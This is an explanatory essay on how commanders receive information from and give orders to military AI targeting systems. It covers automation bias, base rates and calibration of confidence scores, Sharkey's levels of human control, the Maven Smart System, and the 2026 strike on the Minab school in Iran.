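# How people receive information from military AI systems and give them orders

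## What stands between a commander and a military AI system

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort surveillance imagery, propose targets, plan strikes and, in some weapons, choose what to hit. The people in charge of such a system work with it through a human-machine interface. They see a map, a coloured box around an object, a list of options or an alert, and respond with a click, a typed instruction or a switch. Much of what governments promise about human control over military AI depends on this interface, because people can judge only the information it shows them and give only the orders it has controls for.

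A reviewer, the person who checks a proposed target before an attack, might see a drone image in which software has drawn a box around a vehicle and labelled it "rocket launcher". Beside the label is the number 0.91, and underneath is an "approve" button. This example is invented, but its parts are real. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, reports that the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI targeting platform, shows potential targets in live satellite or drone video inside a yellow box. The 0.91 is a confidence score, which a model attaches to its own output and which may differ from the chance that the output is right. A vignette in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* describes a Ukrainian intelligence officer studying enemy markers with such scores.

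If the reviewer presses the button, whether a person has controlled the attack depends on what the reviewer knew. Sari (2026), in a working paper on autonomous weapons, splits the legal duty to verify a target into four elements: gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterizing the target in law, and individuation, which means identifying the actual person or object under attack. For the vehicle, the reviewer would need to know where the image came from and how old it is, how far to trust the image and the label, whether a vehicle in this use is a lawful target, and whether the weapon will hit this vehicle rather than one that has parked there since. A score of 0.91 helps partly with assessing reliability and hardly at all with the other three elements.

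The reviewer must also be able to do more than approve the system's output. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), a paper from the US National Defense University, defines meaningful human involvement as a sustained ability to understand, allow, challenge or override a system's output, either at the point of decision or earlier, through authority over the system's design. In the vehicle example, this would mean giving the reviewer working controls to reject the label, ask for another image, hold the decision, and call off the strike after approving it.

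An "approve" click might mean "yes, that is a rocket launcher" or "yes, destroy it", which are very different decisions that a single platform now handles. The targeting cycle is the sequence in which a military finds a possible target, establishes what and where it is, decides whether to attack, attacks, and checks the result. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) describes AI as speeding up the "find and fix" steps, before anyone authorizes a strike. Maven's interface also covers the later steps. According to CSIS, a user can validate the AI's labels, select a detected target, compare available strike assets by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike, and watch its effects through surveillance feeds. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that this work used to take eight or nine systems.

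### The interface and its two directions

The international standard ISO 9241-110 defines the user interface as all parts of a system that "provide information and controls for the user" to carry out particular tasks. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, starts from this definition. The definition covers both hardware and software, so the interface includes physical abort switches as well as touchscreens.

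The definition covers both the information that travels from the machine to the person and the orders that travel from the person to the machine. Engineers name these from the machine's side, so what the operator enters is "input" and what comes back is "output". In one of Puscas's examples, an operator works through a menu and enters coordinates for an engagement, and the system returns its own coordinates with an assessment of something such as collateral damage. Input or output can fail while the other works well. An operator may see on the display that a weapon is drifting towards the wrong object but have no command that reaches it in time, or may have a working abort switch but no sign that anything is wrong.

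Commanders and designers can exercise some control without an interface, by restricting in advance the types of target a weapon may attack, or the area and period in which it may operate. But these limits are based on assumptions about the battlefield, and when those assumptions are no longer true, somebody has to notice and intervene through an interface. Operators of remote systems depend on the interface even more, because they may be very far away and have no other sensory contact with the machine.

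### The interface problem

The interface problem is that a person can have formal authority over a military AI system but be unable to control it because they lack information, understanding, time or the means to act. These four are worth distinguishing because a person can lack any one of them while having the other three.

A reviewer lacks information if the image of a vehicle is six hours old and the screen doesn't show its age. Even when the screen shows the age, sources and score, the reviewer can still lack understanding, for example of how reliable a score of 0.91 is at dusk or for a type of truck that was rare in the training data. An army artillery targeter described by the journalist Katrina Manson seems to have lacked this understanding. According to GZERO Media's account, he was sceptical at first but began clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets came up, with little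 visibility into why the machine had flagged them. He was accepting potential targets, not ordering strikes, but later decisions build on such approvals.

Psychologists call much of what a controller needs situation awareness. The standard definition, by the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. For example, a reviewer notices a second vehicle behind the first, understands that the two are leaving a clinic, and foresees that both will be on a crowded street when the missile arrives. A reviewer who lacks information fails at the first level, but one who has all the facts can still fail to understand them or foresee what will follow. In addition to understanding the battlefield, the controller has to know what the machine does by itself and where its competence ends.

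Even a well-informed and well-trained reviewer with four seconds per target has formal authority but too little time to use it. Annett and Giordano point out that friction in the older, slower process used to force people to pause and reflect, and that AI removes much of it. People also lack the means to act when the system has no control for the order they want to give, when the control is too deep in a menu, or when the radio link to the weapon is lost.

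Puscas reports a common list of design requirements for interfaces: observability (the operator can monitor the system's state), predictability (the operator understands how it behaves) and directability (the operator can influence it). These correspond fairly well to information, understanding and means. Time has no counterpart on the list, perhaps because it depends less on the machine than on the pace at which commanders choose to work. Addressing one lack can also make another worse. Displays that explain an AI's reasoning are supposed to provide understanding, but Puscas warns that they add complexity, which can compromise control. They also take time to read.

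### Software that advises and weapons that choose

The problem differs between decision-support systems and autonomous weapon systems. A decision-support system analyses data and makes recommendations, but a person decides. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) sorts the uses of these systems into describing (combining data from many sensors), predicting (finding patterns and estimating what may happen) and prescribing (advising a course of action). In 2012, the US Department of Defense defined an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" (quoted by FAS). The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that no definition of autonomous weapon systems has international agreement.

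By these definitions, the system that shows the vehicle on the screen is decision support, even if it used machine learning to find the vehicle, because nothing happens until a person decides. The main risk is that a person who had the chance to make a good decision makes a bad one. With an autonomous weapon, the person either decides earlier, when activating the weapon, or intervenes while it is already acting.

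The boundary between software that advises and weapons that act autonomously is less clear in practice than in the definitions. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, written for the defence publisher Janes, reports on conversations in May 2026 with Palantir, the company behind Maven's software. According to that report, parts of the platform can be so automated that once an operator approves a target, the system makes the whole connection from sensor to weapon. In an example from a Palantir representative, the platform sends a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer and the pilot need only confirm by releasing the missile. These are a vendor's descriptions of its own product, but if they are accurate, software that started out as an adviser now does nearly everything except approve the target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes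 treating the whole kill chain, the process from detecting a target to destroying it, as a weapon system in its own right. Among weapons, some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to attack, usually operate with human approval, but Bode cites reports that Ukrainian forces have used some that strike without it in the last stage of flight.

### What "in the loop" covers

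Officials usually describe the human role by its place in a decision loop. With a person in the loop, the machine does its part, then stops and waits for human input, as Just Security puts it, and engages only if somebody approves. With a person on the loop, the system engages unless somebody stops it. Out of the loop (some authors write "off the loop") means the system selects and attacks targets with no human input.

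US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, anticipates a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report on an unpublished document. In the same report, a Pentagon official says a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". How much that assures depends on what the human does in the loop, which could be as little as pressing a button to start an attack or programming a weapon for its mission, according to ICIP's *Losing control of our humanity*.

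In *Staying in the loop* (2016), the roboticist Noel Sharkey replaced the division between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons with a finer scale of human supervisory control. His *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), written for the states discussing such weapons at the UN, lists five levels, with a verdict on each. The loop labels in the table use the definitions above.

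| Level | The program | The person | Loop | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not choose the target | Deliberates about a target, then starts the attack | In | Ideal |
| 2 | Provides a list of targets | Chooses which to attack | In | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | Selects one target | Must approve before the attack | In | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Selects a target and attacks unless vetoed | Has restricted time to veto | On | Unacceptable |
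| 5 | Selects a target and attacks | Takes no part | Out | Unacceptable |

The reviewer who is shown a single boxed vehicle is at level 3 of Sharkey's scale. If the same reviewer were shown eight boxed vehicles and had to choose which to attack, if any, that would be level 2. The reviewer is in the loop in both cases, but Sharkey accepts level 2, with conditions, and rejects level 3.

Sharkey's reasons come from psychology. Deliberate reasoning is slow and relies on attention and memory, so stress or pressure to answer quickly easily disrupts it. Automatic reasoning is fast, works well for tasks like riding a bicycle, and starts first. It also suppresses doubt, invents causes and intentions, favours whatever somebody has just suggested, and ignores absent evidence. In Sharkey's examples, an observer mistakes people loading muckrakes onto a truck for people loading rifles, or assumes a man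 firing a gun is hostile before noticing the wolf that is after his goats. At Level 3, the reviewer is given a ready-made answer and, when reasoning automatically, tends to accept it.

Sharkey's argument gives good reason to worry about level 3, but it doesn't fully support the flat verdict. The main experimental evidence is Mary Cummings's study of an interface for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight, in which operators at level 3 were significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong. This is evidence that approval catches errors poorly. It doesn't show that level 2 is safe, and Sharkey warns that people may simply take the top entry of a ranked list. How carefully people think also depends on more than the number of options. An operator given one proposal, the raw imagery and twenty minutes can deliberate, while one given a ranked list of eight and twenty seconds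 probably cannot. Annett and Giordano also report that machine-curated options have already narrowed the choices analysts perceive before any human review began.

The wording of Level 4 matters a great deal. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adapt the same scale but describe a human supervisor who "retains the power to override its choices and abort the attack", without mentioning restricted time. Sharkey objects both to the short time allowed for a veto, which leaves no room for doubt, and to the default, under which an attack goes ahead unless someone intervenes. A generous time limit would answer only the first objection. Even then, the supervisor might not stay alert enough to use the time.

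*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) argues that direct human control loses the speed for which armed forces want AI, and proposes that people set the mission while machines carry it out. This is one position in a long dispute over what "meaningful human control" requires. It also makes the interface problem arise earlier, since a commander who sets a mission still has to know how the machine will interpret the order.

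Sharkey's worry about level 3 is called automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. A reviewer can follow wrong advice, such as by approving a mislabelled lorry, or miss something the machine did not flag, such as an unboxed ambulance beside the lorry. High workload, time pressure and high stakes make the bias considerably worse, according to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025). A targeting cell has all three. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's output even when it should be followed. A reviewer who dismisses every alert after seeing one false alarm may let a real rocket launcher fire.

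The remedy for both is trust that matches what the system can do, which researchers have tried to measure in experiments. The number of approvals does not show whether a reviewer has this trust. If the software is right 95 times in 100, a careful reviewer will approve about 95 of 100 proposals, and a careless one will approve all of them. The two differ on about five targets, and nobody can identify those five from an approval log without finding out independently what was there.

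## Reading a target recommendation

The box, the label "rocket launcher" and the 0.91 are the result of a series of processing steps, each of which simplifies the data. The software is meant to do this, because nobody can watch every frame from every drone. But by the time a reviewer reads the label, much of the evidence for judging it is gone, and often nothing on the screen shows that anything is missing.

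### From the sensor to the screen

A camera on a drone or satellite records one place at one moment, in the weather at the time. The system gets no data from that camera about anything outside the frame, hidden under a net, or there only before or after that moment. A Ukrainian interviewee in Air Force Times estimates that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets, because of camouflage. The reviewer should ask when the sensor took the image and what it could not have detected from that position.

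Detection software then scores each region of the image by how closely it resembles the objects in the training data, and draws a box around any region that scores above a threshold someone has chosen. Lowering the threshold finds more launchers but also boxes more tractors. A region that scores just below the threshold looks the same on the screen as empty ground, so a missing box is weak evidence that nothing is there. The reviewer should ask how many launchers the software misses at the current threshold, and ask for a way to display the regions that scored just below it.

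A classifier names an object by dividing a score among a fixed list of types. It might give 0.55 to "rocket launcher", 0.40 to "crane truck" and 0.05 to everything else, but the screen would show only "rocket launcher, 0.55". The second most likely type is also hidden with the many models that detect and classify objects in a single pass. If the list doesn't include drilling rigs, the classifier may label one as something else. The reviewer should ask for the second most likely type and the list of types.

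Fusion merges reports from different sensors and agencies into one entry on the map. Suppose a drone image shows a parked launcher, radar from an hour earlier shows something moving, and an intercepted phone call places a missile unit somewhere within two kilometres. The merged entry may be a single icon with one position and one time stamp, perhaps that of the newest report. The icon no longer shows the disagreement about movement or the age of the call. Fusion can also count one source twice if two agencies pass on the same original report. The reviewer should ask how many of the sources are independent, how old the oldest report is and which sources disagree.

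The software then ranks the entries. A ranking formula may combine the probability that an object matches its label with the object's importance if it does. If it multiplies them, a 30% chance of a launcher worth ten points scores 3 and a 90% chance of a supply truck worth two points scores 1.8, so the launcher ranks higher even though its identification is much less certain. Because the top entry may not be the most certain one, the reviewer should ask what the formula contains and which entries fell below the cutoff.

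Finally, a language model, which is software that generates text, may condense the documents behind an entry into a paragraph. Suppose one analyst wrote "possible launcher under netting at 0600" and another wrote "more likely a crane truck". A summary that reads "launcher observed at 0600" leaves out the first analyst's uncertainty, the netting and the second analyst's disagreement. Language models can also add claims that are not in any of the documents. The reviewer needs a link from each sentence of the summary to the passage it is based on, with the passage's author and date, and the strongest contrary report in its original words.

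Nobody could ask all these questions about every vehicle, but some have the same answer for many targets. Reviewers can learn the threshold, the list of types and the ranking formula in training. The age of the image, the runner-up type and any disagreement between sources change from one target to the next, so the screen has to show them.

### How many of the flags are right

A reviewer also needs to know what share of the software's flags are right. Suppose a region has 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers, and a detector finds 90% of the launchers but wrongly flags 2% of the other vehicles. It flags 90 launchers and 198 of the 9,900 other vehicles, so 31% of its 288 flags are right.

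The 90% detection rate is the chance that a launcher gets a flag. The reviewer needs the chance that a flagged vehicle is a launcher, which depends on how many other vehicles were there to be flagged by mistake. Bayes' theorem, the rule for turning one of these probabilities into the other, gives:

P(launcher | flag) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.0288 ≈ 0.31

The 0.01 is the base rate, the share of launchers among all the vehicles. It depends on the region, so testing the detector alone cannot measure it. The table shows the same detector in regions with different base rates.

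| Launchers among 10,000 vehicles | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 180 | 83% |
| 100 | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 10 | 9 | 200 | 4% |

Overall accuracy is even less helpful. In the region with 100 launchers, the detector classifies 9,792 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, or 98%. Software that never flagged anything would classify 9,900 correctly, or 99%, even though it would miss every launcher.

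The base rate also changes during a campaign. If strikes destroy 80 of the 100 launchers, the detector will flag 18 of the remaining 20 and still flag 198 other vehicles, so the share of correct flags falls from 31% to 8%. The software would be the same, but reviewers who based their trust on its performance in the first week would now trust it far too much.

Analysts use other intelligence to decide where to point a detector, so the vehicles it scans are not a random 10,000. Around a known launch site, perhaps one vehicle in ten is a launcher, and in that case 83% of flags are correct. But the reviewer still has to know which row of the table applies, and this requires somebody to check a sample of past flags against independent evidence of what was there.

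### What a confidence score means

A score of 0.91 means a 91% chance that the vehicle is a launcher only if the score is calibrated. In a calibrated system, 91% of vehicles with a score of 0.91 really are launchers, 60% of those with a score of 0.60 are, and so on. Raw scores may not be calibrated, so engineers have to compare them with cases where they know the answer and then adjust them. The adjustment is reliable only in conditions like those of the comparison.

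Suppose engineers calibrated the detector on a test set in which half the vehicles were launchers. In that set, a score of 0.91 meant odds of 91 to 9, or about 10 to 1, that a vehicle was a launcher. Because launchers and other vehicles were equally common, those odds came entirely from the image. In the invented region, the odds before anyone looks at an image are 1 to 99. Even if the images are just like those in the test, one that scores 0.91 multiplies those odds by about 10, to about 10 to 99. That is a 9% chance, although the screen still shows 0.91. The chance is lower than the 31% for flags in general because 0.91 was a weak score on the test set, where 98% of flags were right.

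A score can also be calibrated on average but wrong in particular conditions. If scores are too low at noon and too high at dusk, the errors may cancel over a whole day, but a reviewer working at dusk will still see scores that are too high. So the reviewer should ask when, where and on what mix of vehicles the engineers checked the score. Even a well-calibrated score applies only to the label, so a score of 0.91 for "building in a naval compound" is no evidence about who uses the building now.

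### What the Maven Smart System adds

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage, and the Maven Smart System now handles most of the steps that turn sensor data into a summary. It fuses more than 150 data inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Aalok Mehta of CSIS, in an explainer on Newsmax, describes it as an overlay that combines sensor data, satellite imagery, intelligence on enemy troops and information on where forces are deployed.

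*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that staff plan strikes in Maven by clicking, dragging and dropping, and finish in minutes what used to take hours or days. During planning for the war with Iran, Maven also suggested targets, issued precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), a Washington Post report based on unnamed sources.

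In early 2026, Maven's language model was Anthropic's Claude, which let people ask the system questions in ordinary language and scanned and summarised documents. Whether it also proposed targets is less clear. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. US forces struck about that many targets that day, so the figure may be the output of the whole system rather than of Claude alone. The two accounts could also differ partly in wording, since a "point of interest" becomes a suggested target once an officer puts it forward.

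In March, the Pentagon was already preparing to replace Claude, after Anthropic refused to let it use the model for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. A new model may leave different things out of its summaries, so reviewers will have to learn what it tends to omit.

The accuracy figure that journalists most often repeat for Maven is out of date. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. The article credits at least the bad-weather figure to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. The numbers therefore describe Maven in 2024 or earlier and are poor evidence about the system that US forces used against Iran. The Pentagon and Palantir declined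 to comment on its performance in that war.

The 60% figure is hard to interpret even as a record of past performance, because it could be the share of real objects that Maven found, the share of its flags that were right, or the share of objects it named correctly. These shares can differ widely. The drop in performance in bad conditions is probably less outdated than the exact numbers, because cloud and darkness remove information before any software processes the image.

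### The strike on the Minab school

Maven also handles targets that no detector found, such as buildings already in a military database. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told reporters that two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building and its grounds.

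Counts of the dead differ. Minab's prosecutor announced a final toll of 156 in early April, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). The dead were 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, seven parents, a pregnant teacher's unborn child, a school bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Iranian state media had earlier reported at least 175 dead. The September Los Angeles Times report puts the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children.

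The building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful force in Iran's military. Satellite images examined by The New York Times show that a fence separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers near the building disappeared, and three public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls appeared. The school also had an entry in a local business listing and a website with dozens of photographs of its pupils, according to the Reuters investigation *Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and years long online presence* (TimesLIVE, 2026).

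The US target database did not reflect these changes. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a list of thousands of potential targets, each with a number and an agency responsible for updating it. People briefed on the preliminary investigation told The New York Times that the DIA data that reached US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters running the war, labelled the school a military target. Officers there created the strike coordinates from this outdated data. On this account, the missiles hit the building the officers had selected, and the error was in the description of the building.

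The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that an analyst recorded the changes in 2019, in a digital tool with no link to MIDB, the official targeting database. Others reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database. MIDB dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual entry. Its more automated replacement is years behind schedule. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, which relays CNN's reporting, adds that analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began.

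Targeting officials were also reportedly using seven-year-old images, so from about 2019. But commercial satellite images showed the new walls and entrances by 2017 and play markings on the ground by 2018. If both reports are accurate, the old images probably already showed signs of a school, and their age cannot be the whole explanation. People who have read that a site is a "naval facility" may interpret an image of it that way, especially if they have no earlier image to compare it with.

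Further checks could have raised doubts about the target. US doctrine allows a commander to order "target vetting", a review of the intelligence behind a target that includes new imagery and disagreements about what the site is. Vetting is optional, but a former senior intelligence official said skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Centcom reviewed targets beforehand, but according to The Decoder, it is unclear whether that review included vetting. Centcom's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site.

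More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in March to ask how extensively the military had used AI in the strikes and whether it would investigate the attack as a war crime. On 13 March, Hegseth announced an investigation led by a general from outside Centcom (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026). The investigators submitted their work in April. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes renewed pressure from Congress in July.

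In mid-October, the report was still secret. Senior Pentagon officials intended to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Draft defence bills in both the House and the Senate would force its disclosure, and the House version would require the Pentagon to send it to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike.

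A UN fact-finding mission reported on 17 September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces carried out the attack and that it was a war crime, because they had failed to verify the target and had acted recklessly. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report, adds that the mission found the US had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site. This fits poorly with the other accounts. In March, one of the Washington Post's sources had said that the target list identified the building as a factory. Until the Pentagon publishes its report, outsiders cannot tell which description the person who approved the strike had read.

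### What is known about AI's part in the strike

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, said publicly in March that US forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. His statement confirms that AI was used in the campaign, but almost everything reported about its role in the school strike comes from anonymous sources.

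In March, most of those people blamed humans. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and build target lists. The sources said these people had overlooked changes in the satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that the site had probably been on a target list already, and warned against assuming that Maven was involved.

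By September, officials directly involved in the Pentagon investigation were describing a larger role for the software. They told the Los Angeles Times that the site was entered into Maven with its old classification and that Maven listed it among the recommended targets for the first day. They also said that some Centcom staff relied too much on the system and expected it to flag outdated information or inconsistencies. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

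These accounts can be reconciled. None of them claims that an AI model examined the school and mistook it for a naval facility. People gave the school that label years earlier and failed to correct it, as Albergotti's sources say. The September account alleges that staff then treated Maven's recommendation as a sign that the label had been checked. That account carries more weight because it comes from people inside the investigation, but its sources are anonymous and nobody can compare it with the report.

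Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. That may be true of software that somebody has set to look. But as he describes common practice, software compared old and new images only after a human reviewer noticed something odd and asked for the comparison. A person familiar with the matter told the Los Angeles Times that Palantir has since added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target, and that these have already caught some anomalies. If so, Maven probably lacked the check that some Centcom staff were counting on.

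### How missing provenance defeats a careful reviewer

Provenance is the record of which sources an item of information came from, how old they are and who checked them. Without it, a reviewer can check an entry many times and learn nothing new. Suppose a second sensor, as good as the first and independent of it, examines the 288 flagged vehicles from the earlier example. It flags about 81 of the 90 launchers and about 4 of the 198 other vehicles, so a vehicle that both sensors flag is a launcher 95% of the time. But if the "second source" is an agency that copied the first sensor's report, it confirms all 288, and the chance that a flagged vehicle is a launcher stays at 31%. The screen may show "two sources" in both cases, and the reviewer cannot tell which it is without the provenance.

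A careful reviewer of the Minab entry could have met the same problem. Nobody has published what the screen showed, but if the reviewer had compared the coordinates with the building, the building with its label, and the label with the aims of the operation, everything would have matched. The reviewer might then have consulted the no-strike list, which records places that forces must not attack. According to the June Los Angeles Times report, US targeting doctrine designates MIDB as the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists. One wrong entry could therefore put a school on the target list and keep it off the no-strike list, and comparing the two lists would not reveal the error.

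Human Rights Watch (2026) counts the use of multiple intelligence sources among the improvements that US forces had made to targeting in recent years. Using multiple sources protects civilians only if the sources are independent, and the reviewer can judge that only by knowing where each source's information came from.

This problem predates AI. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the CIA, using outdated maps, had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, much as some Centcom staff seem to have assumed that Maven would catch stale data. Newer software can make this mistake more likely, because a recommendation generated this morning looks current even when the entry behind it is ten years old.

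For the Minab school, a useful provenance line might have read: "Label predates the wall around this building. Analyst remark of 2019 unresolved." A reviewer would not have needed to know anything about AI to see a reason to stop. The interface could not have shown the analyst's remark, because the remark was in a tool that was not connected to the targeting database. But it could have shown the date the label was last changed, which might have been enough to make somebody ask for a new image.

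Some targeting experts hope that software will compare entries with public sources such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. For the school, this would have added evidence from outside the military's own database. The result would have to list what the software compared and when, or reviewers could again mistake an entry with no flagged problems for a verified one.

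## Deciding whether to accept a recommendation

After reading the label, the score and any provenance the screen shows, the reviewer must accept or reject the recommendation. The recommendation is either right or wrong, although the reviewer doesn't know which, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The vehicle is a launcher | The vehicle is something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer accepts the label "rocket launcher"** | Follows right advice: a launcher stays on the target list | Follows wrong advice: a crane truck stays on the target list |
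| **Reviewer rejects the label** | Rejects right advice: a launcher remains free to fire | Rejects wrong advice: a crane truck comes off the target list |

Automation bias makes people follow wrong advice more often, and algorithm aversion makes them reject correct advice more often. But a single mistake doesn't prove that someone has either bias. A reviewer who relies on a system that is right 99 times in 100 will occasionally follow wrong advice, even if relying on it that much is justified.

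Rejecting correct advice to attack may be the safer mistake, because no attack follows, but rejecting other correct advice can lead to a mistaken attack. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew rejected their combat system's correct identification of a civilian airliner in 1988 and shot it down.

The table also leaves out everything the machine did not flag. Psychologists call it an error of commission when a person acts on wrong advice, and an error of omission when a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. The detector in the earlier example missed 10 of the 100 launchers, and a reviewer who looks only at its flags will miss them too. The Centcom staff who reportedly expected Maven to point out stale data risked an error of omission.

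### What a reviewer's approval adds

That detector flagged 288 vehicles, of which 90 were launchers and 198 were something else. Suppose a careful reviewer rejects 80% of the false flags and 10% of the true ones, leaving 81 launchers and about 40 other vehicles. A hasty reviewer rejects only 20% of the false flags and none of the true ones, leaving 90 launchers and about 158 other vehicles. For comparison, the table includes a reviewer who decides by tossing a coin.

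| Who reviews the 288 flags | Launchers approved | Other vehicles approved | Share of approvals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| Coin-tosser | 45 | 99 | 31% |
| Hasty reviewer | 90 | 158 | 36% |
| Careful reviewer | 81 | 40 | 67% |

The careful reviewer removed 158 false flags and more than doubled the share of correct entries, but also removed nine real launchers. One in three of the vehicles this reviewer approved was still not a launcher. The hasty reviewer removed 40 false flags and no launchers, which improved the list's accuracy only slightly. The coin-tosser rejected 144 flags, far more than the hasty reviewer, without improving the list's accuracy, so a high rejection rate is not evidence of careful review.

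What approval adds depends on how much more often the reviewer approves launchers than other vehicles:

odds after approval = odds before approval × (share of launchers approved / share of other vehicles approved)

Before review, the odds that a flagged vehicle was a launcher were 90 to 198, or 0.45. The careful reviewer approved 90% of launchers and 20% of other vehicles, so approval multiplies the odds by 4.5, to about 2 to 1. The hasty reviewer approved 100% and 80%, so approval multiplies them by only 1.25, to about 4 to 7. For the coin-tosser, the multiplier is 1. To estimate the multiplier for real reviewers, a military would have to find out what a sample of the flagged vehicles actually were, including some the reviewers rejected. Otherwise it would miss launchers rejected by mistake, like the careful reviewer's nine.

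The careful reviewer keeps about 119 more vehicles off the list than the hasty one but mistakenly rejects nine launchers, or about 13 vehicles for each launcher. Whether this is a good tradeoff depends on who is in the vehicles and what the launchers would hit.

### Why reducing one error can increase the other

A reviewer who wants to approve fewer wrong targets can demand more convincing images, but some real launchers also look unconvincing. Suppose the 288 images fall into three groups:

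| How the vehicle looks | Launchers | Other vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Like a launcher | 65 | 35 |
| Could be either | 20 | 60 |
| Like something else | 5 | 103 |

If the reviewer approves only vehicles that look like launchers, 65 approvals are right and 35 are wrong. Approving the doubtful ones as well avoids mistakenly rejecting 20 launchers but adds 60 wrong approvals, for totals of 85 right and 95 wrong. Telling reviewers to "trust the system more" or "be more sceptical" only moves them between these two rules. To reduce both kinds of error, the reviewer needs a way to tell the 20 launchers from the 60 other vehicles in the doubtful group, such as a second image from another angle or more skill in reading the first.

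### Why accurate machines make errors harder to catch

Suppose a much better system is right 99% of the time, and the careful reviewer still rejects 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. Out of 1,000 recommendations, the reviewer rejects eight of the 10 wrong ones and 99 of the 990 right ones. Only about 7% of the reviewer's rejections are then correct, compared with about 95% with the old detector.

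A reviewer who finds out how the rejections turned out will learn that their doubts are nearly always mistaken, and may reasonably stop acting on them. Their commander may agree, because approving all 1,000 recommendations would produce 10 mistakes, while careful review produces 101. But counting mistakes this way leaves out how serious each one is, and one of the 10 could be a strike on a school. The reviewer also gets little practice in recognising errors, because only one recommendation in 100 is wrong.

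Experiments show a similar pattern. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Armed forces still have reason to prefer the more accurate system, even if reviewers check its flags less carefully. If the 99% system produced 288 flags and the reviewer approved all of them, about three would be wrong, compared with about 40 after careful review of the old detector's flags. But the system's accuracy may fall, for example because the enemy starts using decoys or most of the real launchers are gone. Reviewers who have learned to approve everything will then approve the new errors too.

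### AI knowledge and the willingness to switch

Research on this problem is older than today's AI. Mary Cummings, who ran the Tomahawk study that Sharkey cites, wrote about automation bias in time-critical decision aids in 2004. Much of the later research did not cover AI, used small samples or dealt only with aviation.

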